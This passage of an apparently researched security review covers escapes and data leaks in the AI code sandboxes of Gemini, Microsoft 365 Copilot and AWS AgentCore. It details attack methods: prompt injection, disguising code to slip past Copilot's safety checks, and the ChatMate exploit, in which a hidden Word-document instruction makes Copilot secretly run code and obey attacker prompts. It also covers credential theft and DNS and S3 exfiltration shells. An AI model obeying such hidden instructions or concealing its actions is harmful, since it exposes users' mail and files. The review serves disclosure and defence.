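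According to the engineer, the sandboxes also used a copy-on-write file system, in which all sessions read the same base files but store their changes separately. This keeps one user's changes from reaching the next, which fits Rehberger's failure to find old data. But any file included in the base by accident reaches every user. A password loaded into memory before the checkpoint would too, although nobody has reported one in Gemini's sandbox.

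A provider should therefore treat everything in a sandbox image as published, and check the image after the build finishes. Putting less in the image also helps. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview*, the 2026 documentation for another product, describes a trusted runtime that holds an agent's own logic, separate from the sandbox that runs potentially unsafe code. Software that stays in the runtime cannot leak through a file listing in the sandbox.

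### Did some sessions have wider access?

Gemini used Python in the sandbox to look up flights, even though the sandbox's network was blocked. Carta and Gardner learned how this worked from the source code. A program in the sandbox wrote its request to a local channel, software outside the sandbox carried it out, and the reply came back through a second channel. Using message definitions from the big file, the pair wrote their own valid requests and called Google's tools directly.

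This did not work in every sandbox. Gemini plans some tasks by alternating between reasoning and action. If a user asks for the earliest flight from Toronto to New York, it might write a program to search Google Flights and start a sandbox in which that tool is available. The channels also existed in sandboxes that users opened with the run button, but nothing outside the sandbox was listening to them.

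With help from Google's security team, Carta and Gardner tested whether a prompt injection aimed at the planning stage could make Gemini run their code in a sandbox with tools enabled. The attack worked only some of the time, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. When it worked, the code ran in what Carta says "appeared to be" a more privileged sandbox. The extra privilege was access to tools, not more rights on the host.

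The pair hoped to find a more serious flaw. The code contained a reference to a message handler that might have read files on Google's internal machines. If sandboxed code could have called it, the flaw would have belonged in Google's most urgent class. The pair could not reproduce their access reliably enough to find out, so Google's security team investigated and concluded that requests from the sandbox could not reach the handler.

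Some sessions had wider access, and the pair apparently reached one occasionally, but they did not show that this led to Google's internal files. Google treated all code in the sandbox as untrusted and filtered each tool call outside it. Carta still thinks the idea has potential, because code can trigger actions more reliably than a prompt, combine several tools and perhaps tamper with their results. The experiments did not test whether any of this would get past the filters.

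### Google's part and the award

Google provided the preview, suggested the search, and worked with the researchers in a hotel suite the day after they copied the file. Its involvement helped the researchers quickly learn which files were sensitive, and let Google rule out the suspicious message handler without waiting for an attack. It also means that the test does not show how far an uninvited attacker would have got, although the researchers needed only the run button and patience to copy the file.

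Carta and Gardner won the event's Most Valuable Hacker title, which they discussed in Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *Episode 84* (2024) on 15 August. The payment for this finding is not public. Google's review gives only a combined total of $370,000 for the Las Vegas event and a second one in Málaga that October. Neither the review nor Carta's account gives a date for the fix. Carta published on 27 March 2025, more than seven months after the discovery.

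By then Google had removed the run button. The engineer said the reason was low use rather than security, and that the sandbox still handled data analysis and extensions, which connect Gemini to other Google services.

### Later tests

Google held its first bugSWAT devoted to AI in Tokyo in April 2025. According to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, Google received more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, but the total does not show how many reports concerned the sandbox.

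That July, *Running in CIRCLE* (Chua, 2025), a study from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested the code interpreter that Google offers to developers. It used 1,260 prompts for programs likely to exhaust the processor, memory or disk. Sixty were open requests, and the other 1,200 presented the program as a harmless job, such as calibrating a test system. A second language model, GPT-4.1, classified the results. The main results for Gemini are below; the remaining prompts led to faulty code, questions or safer alternatives.

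| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |

Google documented a 30-second limit on running code, so the timeouts Chua treats as a sign of vulnerability may instead show the sandbox correctly stopping runaway programs. The study gives its own time limit as five minutes in one place and three in another, so it's unclear exactly what counted as a timeout. The low refusal rates are more reliable, and they confirm that the model itself will rarely stop such a program.

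Chua kept the prompts within the normal limits of these environments, including 1 to 2 GB of memory, to avoid doing damage. The results therefore don't show whether one customer's program could slow down another's. The study also didn't examine the files inside the sandbox, so it doesn't show whether Google's later builds contain only what the company's reviewers cleared.

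## From Microsoft 365 Copilot's sandbox to the machine beneath it

Gemini's sandbox kept Carta and Gardner away from the host, but the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot was less effective. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and it can read a user's email, files, calendar and chats. Two security teams gained root access inside its sandbox within a year of each other, and the second then took control of the host.

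### Root access without a use

In April 2025 Microsoft added a Python sandbox to the business version of Copilot without announcing it. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes how the Dutch security company Eye Security explored it. Copilot usually ran the team's commands but sometimes explained them instead. The sandbox looked much like ChatGPT's. Jupyter ran the Python under a limited account, and a small program from Microsoft passed code in and results out. Microsoft had switched off outgoing traffic, but the container also held a web proxy, which Bernard took to be preparation for a later feature.

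Some of Microsoft's scripts in the container ran as root, including one that called a standard Linux program every two seconds to check whether Jupyter was still running. The script gave the program's name but not its location, so the system searched a list of folders and ran the first program with that name. The limited account could write to a folder that came before the real program's folder in the list, so the team could put its own program there under the same name, and it ran as root. This is an old and well-known type of error called an untrusted search path.

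Bernard writes that the team gained "absolutely nothing" from root access. It let them look through parts of the container that had been closed to them, but the administrator's home folder was empty and they found no interesting logs. An escape to the host looked "out of the question" because Microsoft had patched every known way of breaking out of a container.

Eye Security reported the flaw on 18 April 2025. On 25 July Microsoft told the company it had fixed the flaw, and closed the case with a rating of moderate severity. Microsoft paid bounties only for important and critical flaws, so Eye Security received a mention on an acknowledgements page but no money. Techzine's *Critical vulnerability discovered in Copilot Enterprise* (2025) reported that attackers could have run code on the "underlying system". Bernard's post uses that phrase for the system inside the container, which the team's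 code never left. Techzine's headline also calls the flaw critical, although Microsoft rated it moderate.

A moderate rating seems fair for what Eye Security had shown. But Bernard's pessimism about an escape applied only to methods already known.

### A second way to become root

Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the data security company Rubrik, published *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* on 6 August 2026, during the Black Hat security conference. The write-up recounts the sandbox escape in four parts.

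Lahav first had to get past Copilot's safety checks. Copilot refused to run code that seemed to inspect the sandbox, for example by listing the running programs. When Lahav compressed the same code and presented the task as a speed test, Copilot nearly always unpacked and ran the code. The checks relied on the code's apparent purpose, which is easy to fake. Lahav did not count this bypass among the five security flaws, which is consistent with the view of OpenAI's developer in 2023 that a model is not a security boundary.

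The sandbox itself was better isolated. It had no internet access, and the metadata endpoint never responded. DNS did not work either, so the DNS leak that Check Point found in ChatGPT would have failed here. Lahav also could not contact other Copilot sessions, whether on the same account or a different one.

This time the error was a wrong file permission, which let the limited account edit the start-up script that launched everything else in the container. The script ran as root, so Lahav gained root access by adding commands to it. The platform discarded the whole sandbox whenever its main services stopped, and the first attempts kept triggering this reset. Lahav rebuilt the environment on a separate virtual machine to find out why.

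Eye Security had looked at the same start-up script in 2025. Bernard describes reading it and following it to the script with the search path error, but doesn't mention being able to change the start-up script itself. Either the team overlooked the write permission or Microsoft introduced it later.

### A sandbox that anyone can rent

As root, Lahav could watch the container's network traffic. One request included the name Azure Container Apps, a service in Microsoft's Azure cloud that runs containers so customers don't have to manage the machines. That request and some settings in the container showed that the sandbox was Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a product for running untrusted code that any Azure customer can rent.

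Microsoft had already published what Lahav presents as a discovery made by gaining root access. Chu (2024), in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*, announced that Copilot used more than 400,000 dynamic sessions a day and that each conversation had its own session.

The discovery still made testing easier. Lahav opened dynamic sessions in a personal Azure account, found the same files and services, and became root the same way. Lahav could then run tests from ordinary scripts instead of persuading a chatbot to run each one. The sessions were also cheap, at $0.03 per session-hour according to *New* (Chu, 2024), the launch announcement from May 2024. A criminal could have practised on a rented copy in the same way, without the attempts passing through Copilot's safety checks.

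It also meant that a flaw in the sandbox would probably affect more than Copilot. Microsoft sold dynamic sessions to other companies to run code written by their own AI products, and in September 2026 Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* still listed the service as generally available.

### An unprotected service on the host

Lahav still could not explain a web service that answered on a local address in the sandbox. It replied "not found" to every request, and the process behind it was invisible from inside the container. The same service appeared in ordinary Container Apps and in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), which runs Kubernetes for customers, so it had to be part of something all these products shared. Lahav rented a normal container, tried millions of possible addresses on the service and found one that accepted requests to store a named setting.

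The service required no authentication, which developers often leave out when only programs on the same machine are supposed to reach a service. A container normally has its own local address, separate from the host's, so code inside it can't reach such services on the host. Dynamic sessions lacked that separation, so a request to the local address reached the host. Lahav counts the missing authentication and the exposed host network as two flaws, and the escape needed both.

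The next error was a path traversal. The service used the name in each request as a location on disk without checking it, so a request could point to almost any folder. The flaw seemed useless at first because Lahav could not see the disk or choose what the service wrote there, and assumed that the service ran in another container as isolated as the first.

Lahav gave up and spent about a month on other research. On returning, Lahav noticed that the service's replies revealed whether a file existed at a given location, which let Lahav explore the disk by guessing names. Some guesses matched files left by cloud-init, a program that sets up a virtual machine when it first starts. An application container would not have those files. The service was writing to the host as root.

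Lahav then had the service write into a folder that the host shared with the sandbox, and could finally read the result, a settings file for the software that downloads containers. The service belonged to Azure Container Runtime. In a conference abstract, Lahav places it more precisely in image streaming, an AKS feature that lets a host start a container before the download finishes.

The service copied text from the request into the settings file without checking it, an injection flaw that let a request add its own lines. Lahav also found a way to redirect the file to a different location, and could then write nearly any content to nearly any file on the host. Because some system files determine which code a machine runs, this amounted to control of the host, and Lahav soon had a root command line there.

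The sandbox could send requests to a privileged program on the host, and that program carried them out. Lahav used this route rather than exploiting the Linux kernel or the container software, so the patching that had impressed Bernard made no difference.

### What the host had that the sandbox lacked

Lahav found only one customer's work on the host and reports no stolen credentials. The host was valuable because it had outbound internet access, which it needed to download containers and communicate with Azure's management systems. Microsoft had blocked traffic from the sandbox, but code running as root on the host could contact a server anywhere.

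Lahav first used this to steal documents. A small program watched the folder where Copilot placed uploaded files and sent them out through the host. The attack worked but reached only the files in one session. Copilot could also open the user's mailbox and the company documents the user had access to, but hardly any of that data entered the sandbox.

About a week later Lahav realised that the connection could also carry prompts in the other direction:

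Attacker's server ↔ host ↔ sandbox ↔ Copilot

The attacker types a request, such as one for the victim's latest emails. The request passes through the host to the sandbox, where a program returns it to Copilot as code output. Copilot carries out the request with the victim's permissions and passes the answer back into the sandbox, and from there it reaches the attacker. The attacker can use each answer to choose the next request, until the conversation reaches its turn limit. Lahav calls the technique remote prompt execution and named the exploit ChatMate.

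The attack began with a Word document that looked like routine business correspondence, with instructions hidden behind a white rectangle. The victim had to upload the document and ask Copilot to fill in the details. The hidden instructions were for Copilot to run the attacker's code without mentioning it and to treat the output as further instructions.

That last instruction exploited a weakness in the model, which the sandbox could not have prevented. If Copilot had not followed instructions in a program's output, the attacker could still have stolen uploaded documents but could not have searched the mailbox this way. The sandbox flaws gave the attacker a connection that Microsoft had meant to block. Check Point's Gmail demonstration, published a month later, relied on much the same combination of model and sandbox weaknesses.

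### The recorded demonstration and the larger claims

Lahav recorded the ChatMate demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, so its internet connection to the attacker is simulated. Lahav states that everything else in the recording is real. Lahav also reports having sent uploaded documents out over the host's network, which makes the simulated connection more plausible. But the recording does not show the whole attack, from the Word document to a remote attacker typing prompts, working over a live connection.

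Rubrik calls ChatMate the first documented case of remote prompt execution, a claim that depends on a fairly narrow definition. Lahav acknowledges that the security company Varonis had already built a similar loop, called Reprompt, in which an attacker's server sent Copilot new instructions based on its earlier replies. Reprompt used Copilot's normal internet features, and Varonis did not publicly show a person reading complete answers and typing the next question. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes another two-way channel, in a different Microsoft agent, where a malicious Skill (an add-on) fetched commands from an attacker's server and sent back email, files and chat history.

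Rubrik has publicly described greater potential damage than it demonstrated. Joe Hladik, the head of Rubrik Zero Labs, said an attacker could have gained control of "probably hundreds, thousands, or much more" of the files in a company's Microsoft account (Villamil, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*). This is possible, but Copilot acted with the permissions of the person who uploaded the document, so the attacker could reach whatever that employee could open, which might be most of the company's files or only a small share of them.

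The Information's *New Microsoft Copilot Security Flaws Show How AI Can Leak Customer Secrets* reports Rubrik's claim that the attack would have worked on any of Copilot's more than 20 million corporate customers. They all depended on the same kind of sandbox, so it is reasonable to claim that all were exposed, but each attack still needed someone to upload a malicious document and Copilot to follow its instructions. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's announcement of the research, Fiehler (2026) calls the attack "relatively easy to do". That could be true for someone who already had the finished exploit, but finding and combining the flaws was hard enough that Lahav put the work aside for a month.

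A victim would probably not have noticed the attack. Hladik told The Information that it would not have looked suspicious in Copilot's logs. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that customers can view Copilot's activity in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, but did not immediately comment on whether those logs include activity in the sandbox. Logging was also limited for companies that rented dynamic sessions for their own products. As of May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, code interpreter sessions sent no session logs to Azure's log service, and customers who wanted a record had to keep one in their own application.

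### Isolation between customers

After taking control of the host, Lahav looked for other customers' containers and found none. Lahav writes that "we were alone on the node" and that Azure's isolation held.

A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview* promised that sessions were isolated from each other and from the host environment. Each ran in its own sandbox under Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. The launch announcement recommended the product for "hostile multi-tenant scenarios", in which some customers may attack others.

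The platform's design helps explain how escaping a container inside Hyper-V could lead to a host with no other users on it. *Project Legion* (Law, 2024) describes the system under dynamic sessions, which uses pools of virtual machines that can run further virtual machines inside them. Bernard had seen a folder called "legion" on the host of Copilot's sandbox in 2025. Lahav therefore probably took over a small virtual machine that served a single session, with the container inside it and the Hyper-V boundary around it. If so, Lahav escaped from the container but never tested Hyper-V. Neither Lahav nor Microsoft has confirmed this, and the machine might instead have been a larger one that happened to hold only one session.

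In either case, Lahav's test supported Microsoft's promise about other sessions but contradicted its promise about the host. Microsoft could argue that the "host environment" means only what lies outside Hyper-V, but that distinction would hardly help a Copilot user whose documents had been taken out through the machine inside Hyper-V.

This kind of outer boundary matters because containers can fail in many ways. In April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw. On 1 May Microsoft warned Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) customers that ordinary code in any container could use the flaw to become root on the node, and said that tests on AKS nodes had confirmed this.

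Companies that build on dynamic sessions are partly responsible for keeping their users' sessions separate. An application chooses an identifier for each session, such as the user's ID or the conversation's ID, and Azure reopens the existing session when it receives the same identifier. Azure checks that the application has permission to use the service, but not which of the application's users made the request. Microsoft therefore tells developers to treat the identifiers as sensitive and to make sure that users can reach only their own sessions. An application that accepted any identifier a user sent could expose another user's files even if Hyper-V isolated the sessions correctly.

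None of the researchers named so far documented an attacker breaking into another customer's sandbox, or reading another customer's files from a host, in a hosted code interpreter or cloud coding agent. Check Point came closest with a message channel that carried data from one user's ChatGPT account to another's, but it required a malicious instruction in the victim's own session. The files that Rehberger found shared between custom GPTs all belonged to the same user.

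This is encouraging, though not strong evidence that the boundary is sound. Few outsiders have publicly reported reaching a host, and Lahav found no neighbours to attack on this one. Researchers also generally have to avoid strangers' data, so they may stop before they can prove that the boundary can be crossed. Other parts of Azure have had similar problems. For the same Black Hat conference, Microsoft (2026) listed a talk by its own researcher Shay Shavit on flaws in Azure Automation, a service that runs customers' administrative scripts, and on using those flaws to take over identities across tenants.

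### Microsoft's response in 2025 and 2026

Lahav reported the root flaw and the path traversal to Microsoft on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the root flaw on 19 March and the path traversal in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 bounty. The table compares this response with Microsoft's handling of Eye Security's report.

| | Eye Security: root | Lahav: root | Lahav: escape to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
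| Reported | 18 April 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 |
| Fixed | By 25 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 | Mid-April 2026 |
| Time to fix | Up to 98 days | 37 days | About nine weeks |
| Published rating | Moderate | None | Critical; CVSS 8.8 |
| Bounty | None | None listed separately | $48,000 |

Press accounts give different dates. Villamil writes that Microsoft had patched the flaw by mid-March, which is roughly when it fixed the root flaw but a month before the fix for the escape. The Information dates Rubrik's report to April. Lahav's timeline is more detailed, and the vulnerability catalogue partly supports it. The flaw's entry in the catalogue, MITRE's *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), lists 11 March as the date Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2026-32193. That makes an April report less likely but doesn't rule it out, because companies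 can reserve numbers in advance.

Microsoft seems to have judged both reports by what the researchers could reach. Eye Security had root in a disposable container but could do nothing useful with it, while Lahav reached the host and had a route to the victim's mailbox. Microsoft may have fixed the second root flaw faster because its process had improved, or because the same report included an escape.

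Root access may also have mattered less to the escape than its place in the attack suggests. Lahav had contacted the mysterious service before becoming root, and root access mainly helped by revealing that the sandbox was a product anyone could rent, which a search of Microsoft's announcements would also have revealed. Taking root access more seriously in 2025 therefore would not necessarily have prevented the 2026 escape. A better criticism is that Microsoft fixed one error in the scripts that ran as root, but less than a year later the limited account could edit another of those scripts. If the account already had that permission in 2025, checking who could write to each script would have caught the mistake.

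Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), published on 9 June, credits Lahav and rates the flaw critical on Microsoft's own scale, although its CVSS score of 8.8 falls in the high band. The score is based on an attacker who can already run code on the machine with few rights, needs no help from a victim, and can do serious damage beyond the component that contains the flaw. Copy Fail has the same values except that its raters did not count the damage as spreading to another component, which is why it scored a full point lower, at 7.8.

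The 8.8 score covers only the flaw in the host service, not the whole ChatMate attack. ChatMate needed a victim to upload the Word document, but it could begin from anywhere, whereas the score assumes an attacker who is already on the machine. Lahav's article gives 8.8 as the score for the complete route from Copilot's sandbox to the victim's data, which nobody has scored separately.

Microsoft's advisory names only AKS, but Lahav also lists Container Apps, dynamic sessions and Copilot as affected. An administrator checking Microsoft's advisories for Copilot flaws would not have learned from this one that Copilot's sandbox had been open to the same attack. The advisory records no known exploitation, but because it covers only AKS, it does not settle whether anyone used the flaw against Copilot. The Information reported that it was unclear whether any customers were affected.

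Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own, but AKS customers had to install a newer node image. The attack on their machines did not require an AI assistant. According to the advisory, an attacker had to run code in a container that shared the host's network, and Lahav adds that image streaming had to be on. An outsider could also have attacked through a customer's own web application if it could be tricked into sending requests to local addresses. By Lahav's dates, Microsoft told AKS customers about the problem almost two months after the fix was ready.

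## Credentials and network access in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter

Amazon rents its code interpreter to other companies, which want the code they run there to work with files in their own cloud accounts. Its metadata endpoint is therefore designed to supply temporary credentials, unlike the one Lahav tried from inside Copilot's sandbox, which never responded. Three security companies that tested Amazon's product in 2025 and 2026 found that code could obtain these credentials and send data out, even in a mode that Amazon described as completely isolated.

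Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells the interpreter as part of Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running AI agents. Developers build the interpreter into their own chatbots and agents. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) dates the preview to 16 July 2025 and the general release to 13 October. The preview edition of AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* lists Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as supported languages and gives a default running time of 15 minutes, which customers can extend to eight hours.

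Every session runs in its own Firecracker microVM, the technology behind AWS's Lambda service. None of the researchers reported escaping the microVM, either to the host or to another customer's session. Their findings concern the code's permissions and network access, both of which the customer chooses.

The interpreter's permissions in the customer's AWS account, such as the right to read certain files, come from an execution role. AWS supplies a ready-made interpreter without a role, and customers can create their own interpreter and attach a role to it. AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* lists three network modes. Public mode gives the code access to the whole internet, and sandbox mode is supposed to block nearly all of that access. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network inside AWS whose rules the customer writes.

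### Temporary credentials inside the microVM

AWS issues temporary credentials for an execution role, and programs in the microVM get them from the metadata endpoint. A program signs its requests to AWS services with these credentials, and AWS checks each request against the role's permissions. Anyone who copies the credentials can use them to sign requests from another computer until the credentials expire.

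Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* (Nigel Sood, 2025) describes how anyone with permission to run code in a custom interpreter can use its role without stealing credentials. Suppose an employee isn't allowed to open the payroll files but can use an interpreter whose role can read them. The employee can get the files by telling the interpreter to fetch them, so the company has given the employee more access than it intended, even though the sandbox is working as designed.

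Companies had few good ways to prevent or notice this. AWS did not let them attach an access rule to an individual interpreter. Its activity log, CloudTrail, recorded the creation of an interpreter, but recorded its use only if the customer enabled and paid for extra logging. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, organisations have been able to limit access to all their AgentCore resources since November 2026. This fills part of the gap, but the policies apply to an organisation, a group of accounts or one account, not to a single interpreter.

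Sood then tested whether sandbox mode protected the role any better, as reported in Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*. In this mode, code could reach Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, but not most other AWS services. The code accessed S3 through ordinary signed requests, so the credentials had to be somewhere in the microVM. Sood's first attempts to read the metadata endpoint failed with a "forbidden" error from a filter that searched the submitted code for two pieces of text, the start of the endpoint's address and part of a path on it. When Sood's code assembled the address from fragments, the filter let it through and the endpoint returned the credentials.

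A program can produce a given address in many ways, so a filter that searches the program's text for the address will stop only people who aren't trying to avoid it. Copilot's safety checks failed for a similar reason when Lahav disguised a program's purpose. Blocking the request itself would have worked, but it would also have cut off credentials for legitimate programs in the microVM.

Sood used the copied credentials on another computer to call an AWS service that the sandbox could not reach, and the call succeeded. Sandbox mode restricted where code inside the microVM could connect, but it did not change the role's permissions, which applied wherever the credentials were used.

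Sood had submitted the code and could read its output, so this test needed no hidden channel out of the sandbox. It therefore represents an attack by a dishonest employee, or by an intruder who already has some access to the company's AWS account. A stranger who reached the model through prompt injection would also have needed a way to get the credentials out of the sandbox.

AWS told Sonrai Security that access to the metadata endpoint was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting roles to the permissions they needed. It also added a page about credentials to its developer guide. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* now warns that any code in the microVM can obtain the role's credentials from the endpoint.

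AWS is right that a program that signs its own requests needs credentials. The alternative is a credential broker, which keeps them outside the sandbox. But if AWS expected code to read the endpoint, it is odd that the service rejected the most obvious attempts. A customer who tried once and saw the error could reasonably have concluded that code in the sandbox could not read the credentials.

### What a thief gains from a narrow and a broad role

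Suppose a chain of shops keeps its sales reports in one S3 bucket, a named store for files, and has an agent analyse them in sandbox mode. The company could create a role that can only read this bucket, or use the default role from AWS's starter toolkit, which BeyondTrust (2026) found could read every bucket in the account. The default role also had full access to DynamoDB, AWS's database service, and to Secrets Manager, where companies store passwords and keys.

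| | Role limited to one bucket | Starter toolkit's default role |
|---|---|---|
| Files in S3 | The sales reports | Every file in every bucket |
| DynamoDB databases | Nothing | All records, which the thief can also change |
| Secrets Manager | Nothing | Every stored password and key |
| After the credentials expire | Copies of the reports | Copies of everything taken, and passwords that still work |

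With the narrow role, malicious code in the sandbox could already read the sales reports, so stolen credentials only let the thief keep reading them from another computer for a while.

Stealing the credentials matters much more with the broad role. According to AWS, sandbox mode allowed connections only to S3, so code inside the sandbox could not have used the role's permission to read passwords. A thief with the stolen credentials could use that permission from their own computer. A stolen password for a payment service would then keep working until the company changed it, long after the role's temporary credentials had expired.

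Customers could easily end up with a role like this by accident. BeyondTrust notes that other open-source examples used the toolkit's role and that AWS let the same role serve several parts of AgentCore. A component that connects agents to outside services may need to read passwords, but an interpreter that adds up sales figures does not.

Some default roles also gave one agent access to others. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes an automatically created role that could run any code interpreter in the account, call any agent, and read or alter any agent's stored memory. An attacker who took over the least important agent could have reached the others through it. "Agent God Mode", the second part of Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock*, describes similarly excessive permissions. AWS now tells customers that the policies its command-line tool creates are for development and testing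 and are too broad for production.

An interpreter that only does arithmetic or draws charts from uploaded files needs no role. BeyondTrust's later study, *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, points out that the role is optional and that a microVM without one has no credentials to steal.

### Session tokens and forged requests

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related weakness in AgentCore Runtime, a separate service that runs agent programs written by customers and is not meant to run code from strangers. Like the interpreter, it uses a microVM with a metadata endpoint. Unit 42 found that this endpoint returned the role's credentials without requiring a program to request a session token first.

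The missing requirement matters because of an attack called server-side request forgery. For example, an agent might summarise any web page whose address a user provides. An attacker can try to get the credentials without running any code, by giving the agent the address of the metadata endpoint. The agent's program fetches that address from inside the microVM, where the endpoint is reachable, and may then show the attacker the credentials.

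A token requirement usually stops this. The program must first obtain a token with a different type of request, then attach it to its request for the credentials, and an attacker who controls only the address can't do either.

Code running in the microVM can request a token as any legitimate program would, then request the credentials. Unit 42 therefore treated the missing token requirement as a serious risk in Runtime but not as a vulnerability in Code Interpreter, whose purpose is to run arbitrary code. In tests from May 2026, BeyondTrust read credentials from several AgentCore services using the token procedure.

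In one of those tests, on AgentCore's browser tool, BeyondTrust got past the protection by controlling the browser from outside through its automation interface. A web page open in the browser could not have requested a token, because browsers block that type of request to another site unless the site permits it. BeyondTrust used the interface to change the request after it left the page and to add the token to the next request. The endpoint then returned the role's credentials.

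Unit 42 reported its findings on 17 November 2025. It had shown that the endpoint worked without a token, but did not report a forged-request attack on a real agent. From 14 February 2026, AWS required tokens for all newly deployed agents. Customers could turn off access without a token on existing agents, and Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* rates leaving it on as a medium risk. In Code Interpreter, AWS added support for tokens but kept access without them for accounts that already used these services. That choice is defensible, because requiring tokens there would have done little to stop code already running in the sandbox.

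### DNS lookups from sandbox mode

In 2025, Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust set up an interpreter in sandbox mode and had it try to contact a monitoring server on the internet. The connection failed, as it should have, but the server recorded a DNS lookup of its name. The sandbox was therefore open to DNS tunnelling, the technique Check Point used to get data out of ChatGPT.

BeyondTrust reported this to AWS on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced the lookup within three days but asked BeyondTrust to demonstrate two-way communication. By 20 October, McQuade had built a remote shell that ran entirely over DNS. Each answer from BeyondTrust's server carried three characters of a command into the sandbox, disguised as part of an IP address.

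The demonstration begins with a prompt injection in a CSV file, which tells the model to write code that opens the DNS channel. BeyondTrust used the channel to list the buckets in a test account and read three files of invented customer records, access keys and revenue figures. It did not need to copy any credentials, because the sandbox was allowed to use S3 and the role could read the bucket.

The attack worked only if the agent let an outsider's file influence its code. How much an attacker could take depended on the role, though the session's own files were exposed even without one. BeyondTrust suggested that an attacker could also get in through a compromised software library, since the interpreter came with more than 270 third-party libraries, but it did not demonstrate this.

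Unit 42 found the same leak before BeyondTrust had published anything. The settings on the metadata endpoint included a URL for uploading logs to an S3 bucket in one of AWS's own accounts. The microVM had to resolve S3's domain name to use that URL, so the team tried other names and found that google.com resolved too. The team then looked up a name containing the text "my-secret", and its own name server received the query.

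In its conclusion, Unit 42 describes a complete attack that sends the role's credentials out through DNS, but its documented test sent only the placeholder text. Unit 42 inferred the complete attack from two separate results. There is little doubt that it would have worked, since BeyondTrust had sent whole files through DNS.

The log address mattered less than what it revealed about DNS. It allowed uploads to only one location, which AWS had set aside for the interpreter's logs. An error message disclosed an AWS access key ID, which Unit 42 used to work out the internal account number. Neither the ID nor the account number gives access to anything without the secret key, and AWS said the behaviour was expected.

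AWS deployed a first fix for the DNS leak to production on 1 November 2025. On 17 November, the day Unit 42 sent its report, AWS told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix because of "other factors" and was working on a better one. On 23 December it said it would not fix the leak and would change its description of sandbox mode instead. A week later it gave McQuade a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

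BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS blocked DNS tunnelling from sandbox mode on 15 April, 30 days after publication and 226 days after the original report. BeyondTrust noted the fix in a 22 April update to its article.

Mariusz Gebala, a cloud security practitioner, checked sandbox mode in AWS's Frankfurt region on 26 April. The names of AWS's own services still resolved, but google.com and github.com no longer did. BeyondTrust dates the fix to 15 April, which conflicts with Gebala's suggestion that AWS had closed the leak before Unit 42 published on 7 April. He also suggests that Unit 42 may have been describing public mode, but AWS had confirmed in its public statement that sandbox mode allowed DNS.

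### Whether the open DNS was a flaw

AWS did not accept that the DNS leak was a defect. In a statement BeyondTrust published in March 2026, AWS said its services were "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode was for customers who wanted substantial restrictions with little configuration, and that DNS was on because code in this mode needed S3 and had to look up S3's name before connecting. Customers who wanted complete isolation could use VPC mode, where they could control DNS.

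The researchers objected that AWS's documentation had originally promised "complete isolation with no external access" in sandbox mode. Unit 42 argued that customers who believed this would attach powerful roles they would never have given to an interpreter with internet access. Correcting the documentation could come too late for those customers, because they had already chosen the role and might never read the page again.

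AWS's technical reason was also weaker than it sounds. Code that uses S3 needs to look up S3's domain names, but not names under domains controlled by outsiders. The April fix made this distinction and left S3 working. The November rollback suggests the change was harder than it looks from outside, perhaps because it broke some customers' work, but AWS has not publicly explained the "other factors".

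The severity score is also hard to reconcile with AWS's position. BeyondTrust first proposed a CVSS score of 8.1, and AWS settled on 7.5, which is still in the high band. Yet the flaw received no CVE number, which Gebala attributes to its classification as documented behaviour. When BeyondTrust reported the flaw, AWS's documentation described complete isolation. The DNS leak was therefore a flaw by AWS's own description until AWS rewrote the documentation to cover it.

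The metadata finding is different because AWS's description of Sandbox mode concerned the network, and AWS's own examples showed code in that mode using the role to read S3. Customers could have worked out, as Sood did, that the credentials were inside the sandbox, though it would have been better for AWS to say so from the start.

Some outside experts thought the argument about a bug missed the main issue. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, that the case showed that barriers around a network are not enough for AI agents that run code. That is too pessimistic about this barrier, which AWS repaired, but code in sandbox mode still had another way out.

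### Storage buckets that belong to someone else

After the DNS fix, Sood tested S3, the one outside service that sandbox mode was meant to allow. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that code in the sandbox could read from and write to buckets outside the customer's account and even its organisation. All S3 customers use the same service, so a network rule that permits S3 as a whole also permits an attacker's bucket.

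An attacker can put commands in a bucket they own and have a program in the sandbox fetch them, run them, and write the results back to the bucket. Sood and McQuade built a remote shell this way and tested it through a web application vulnerable to prompt injection. As with the DNS shell, the attacker first had to get a program running in the interpreter.

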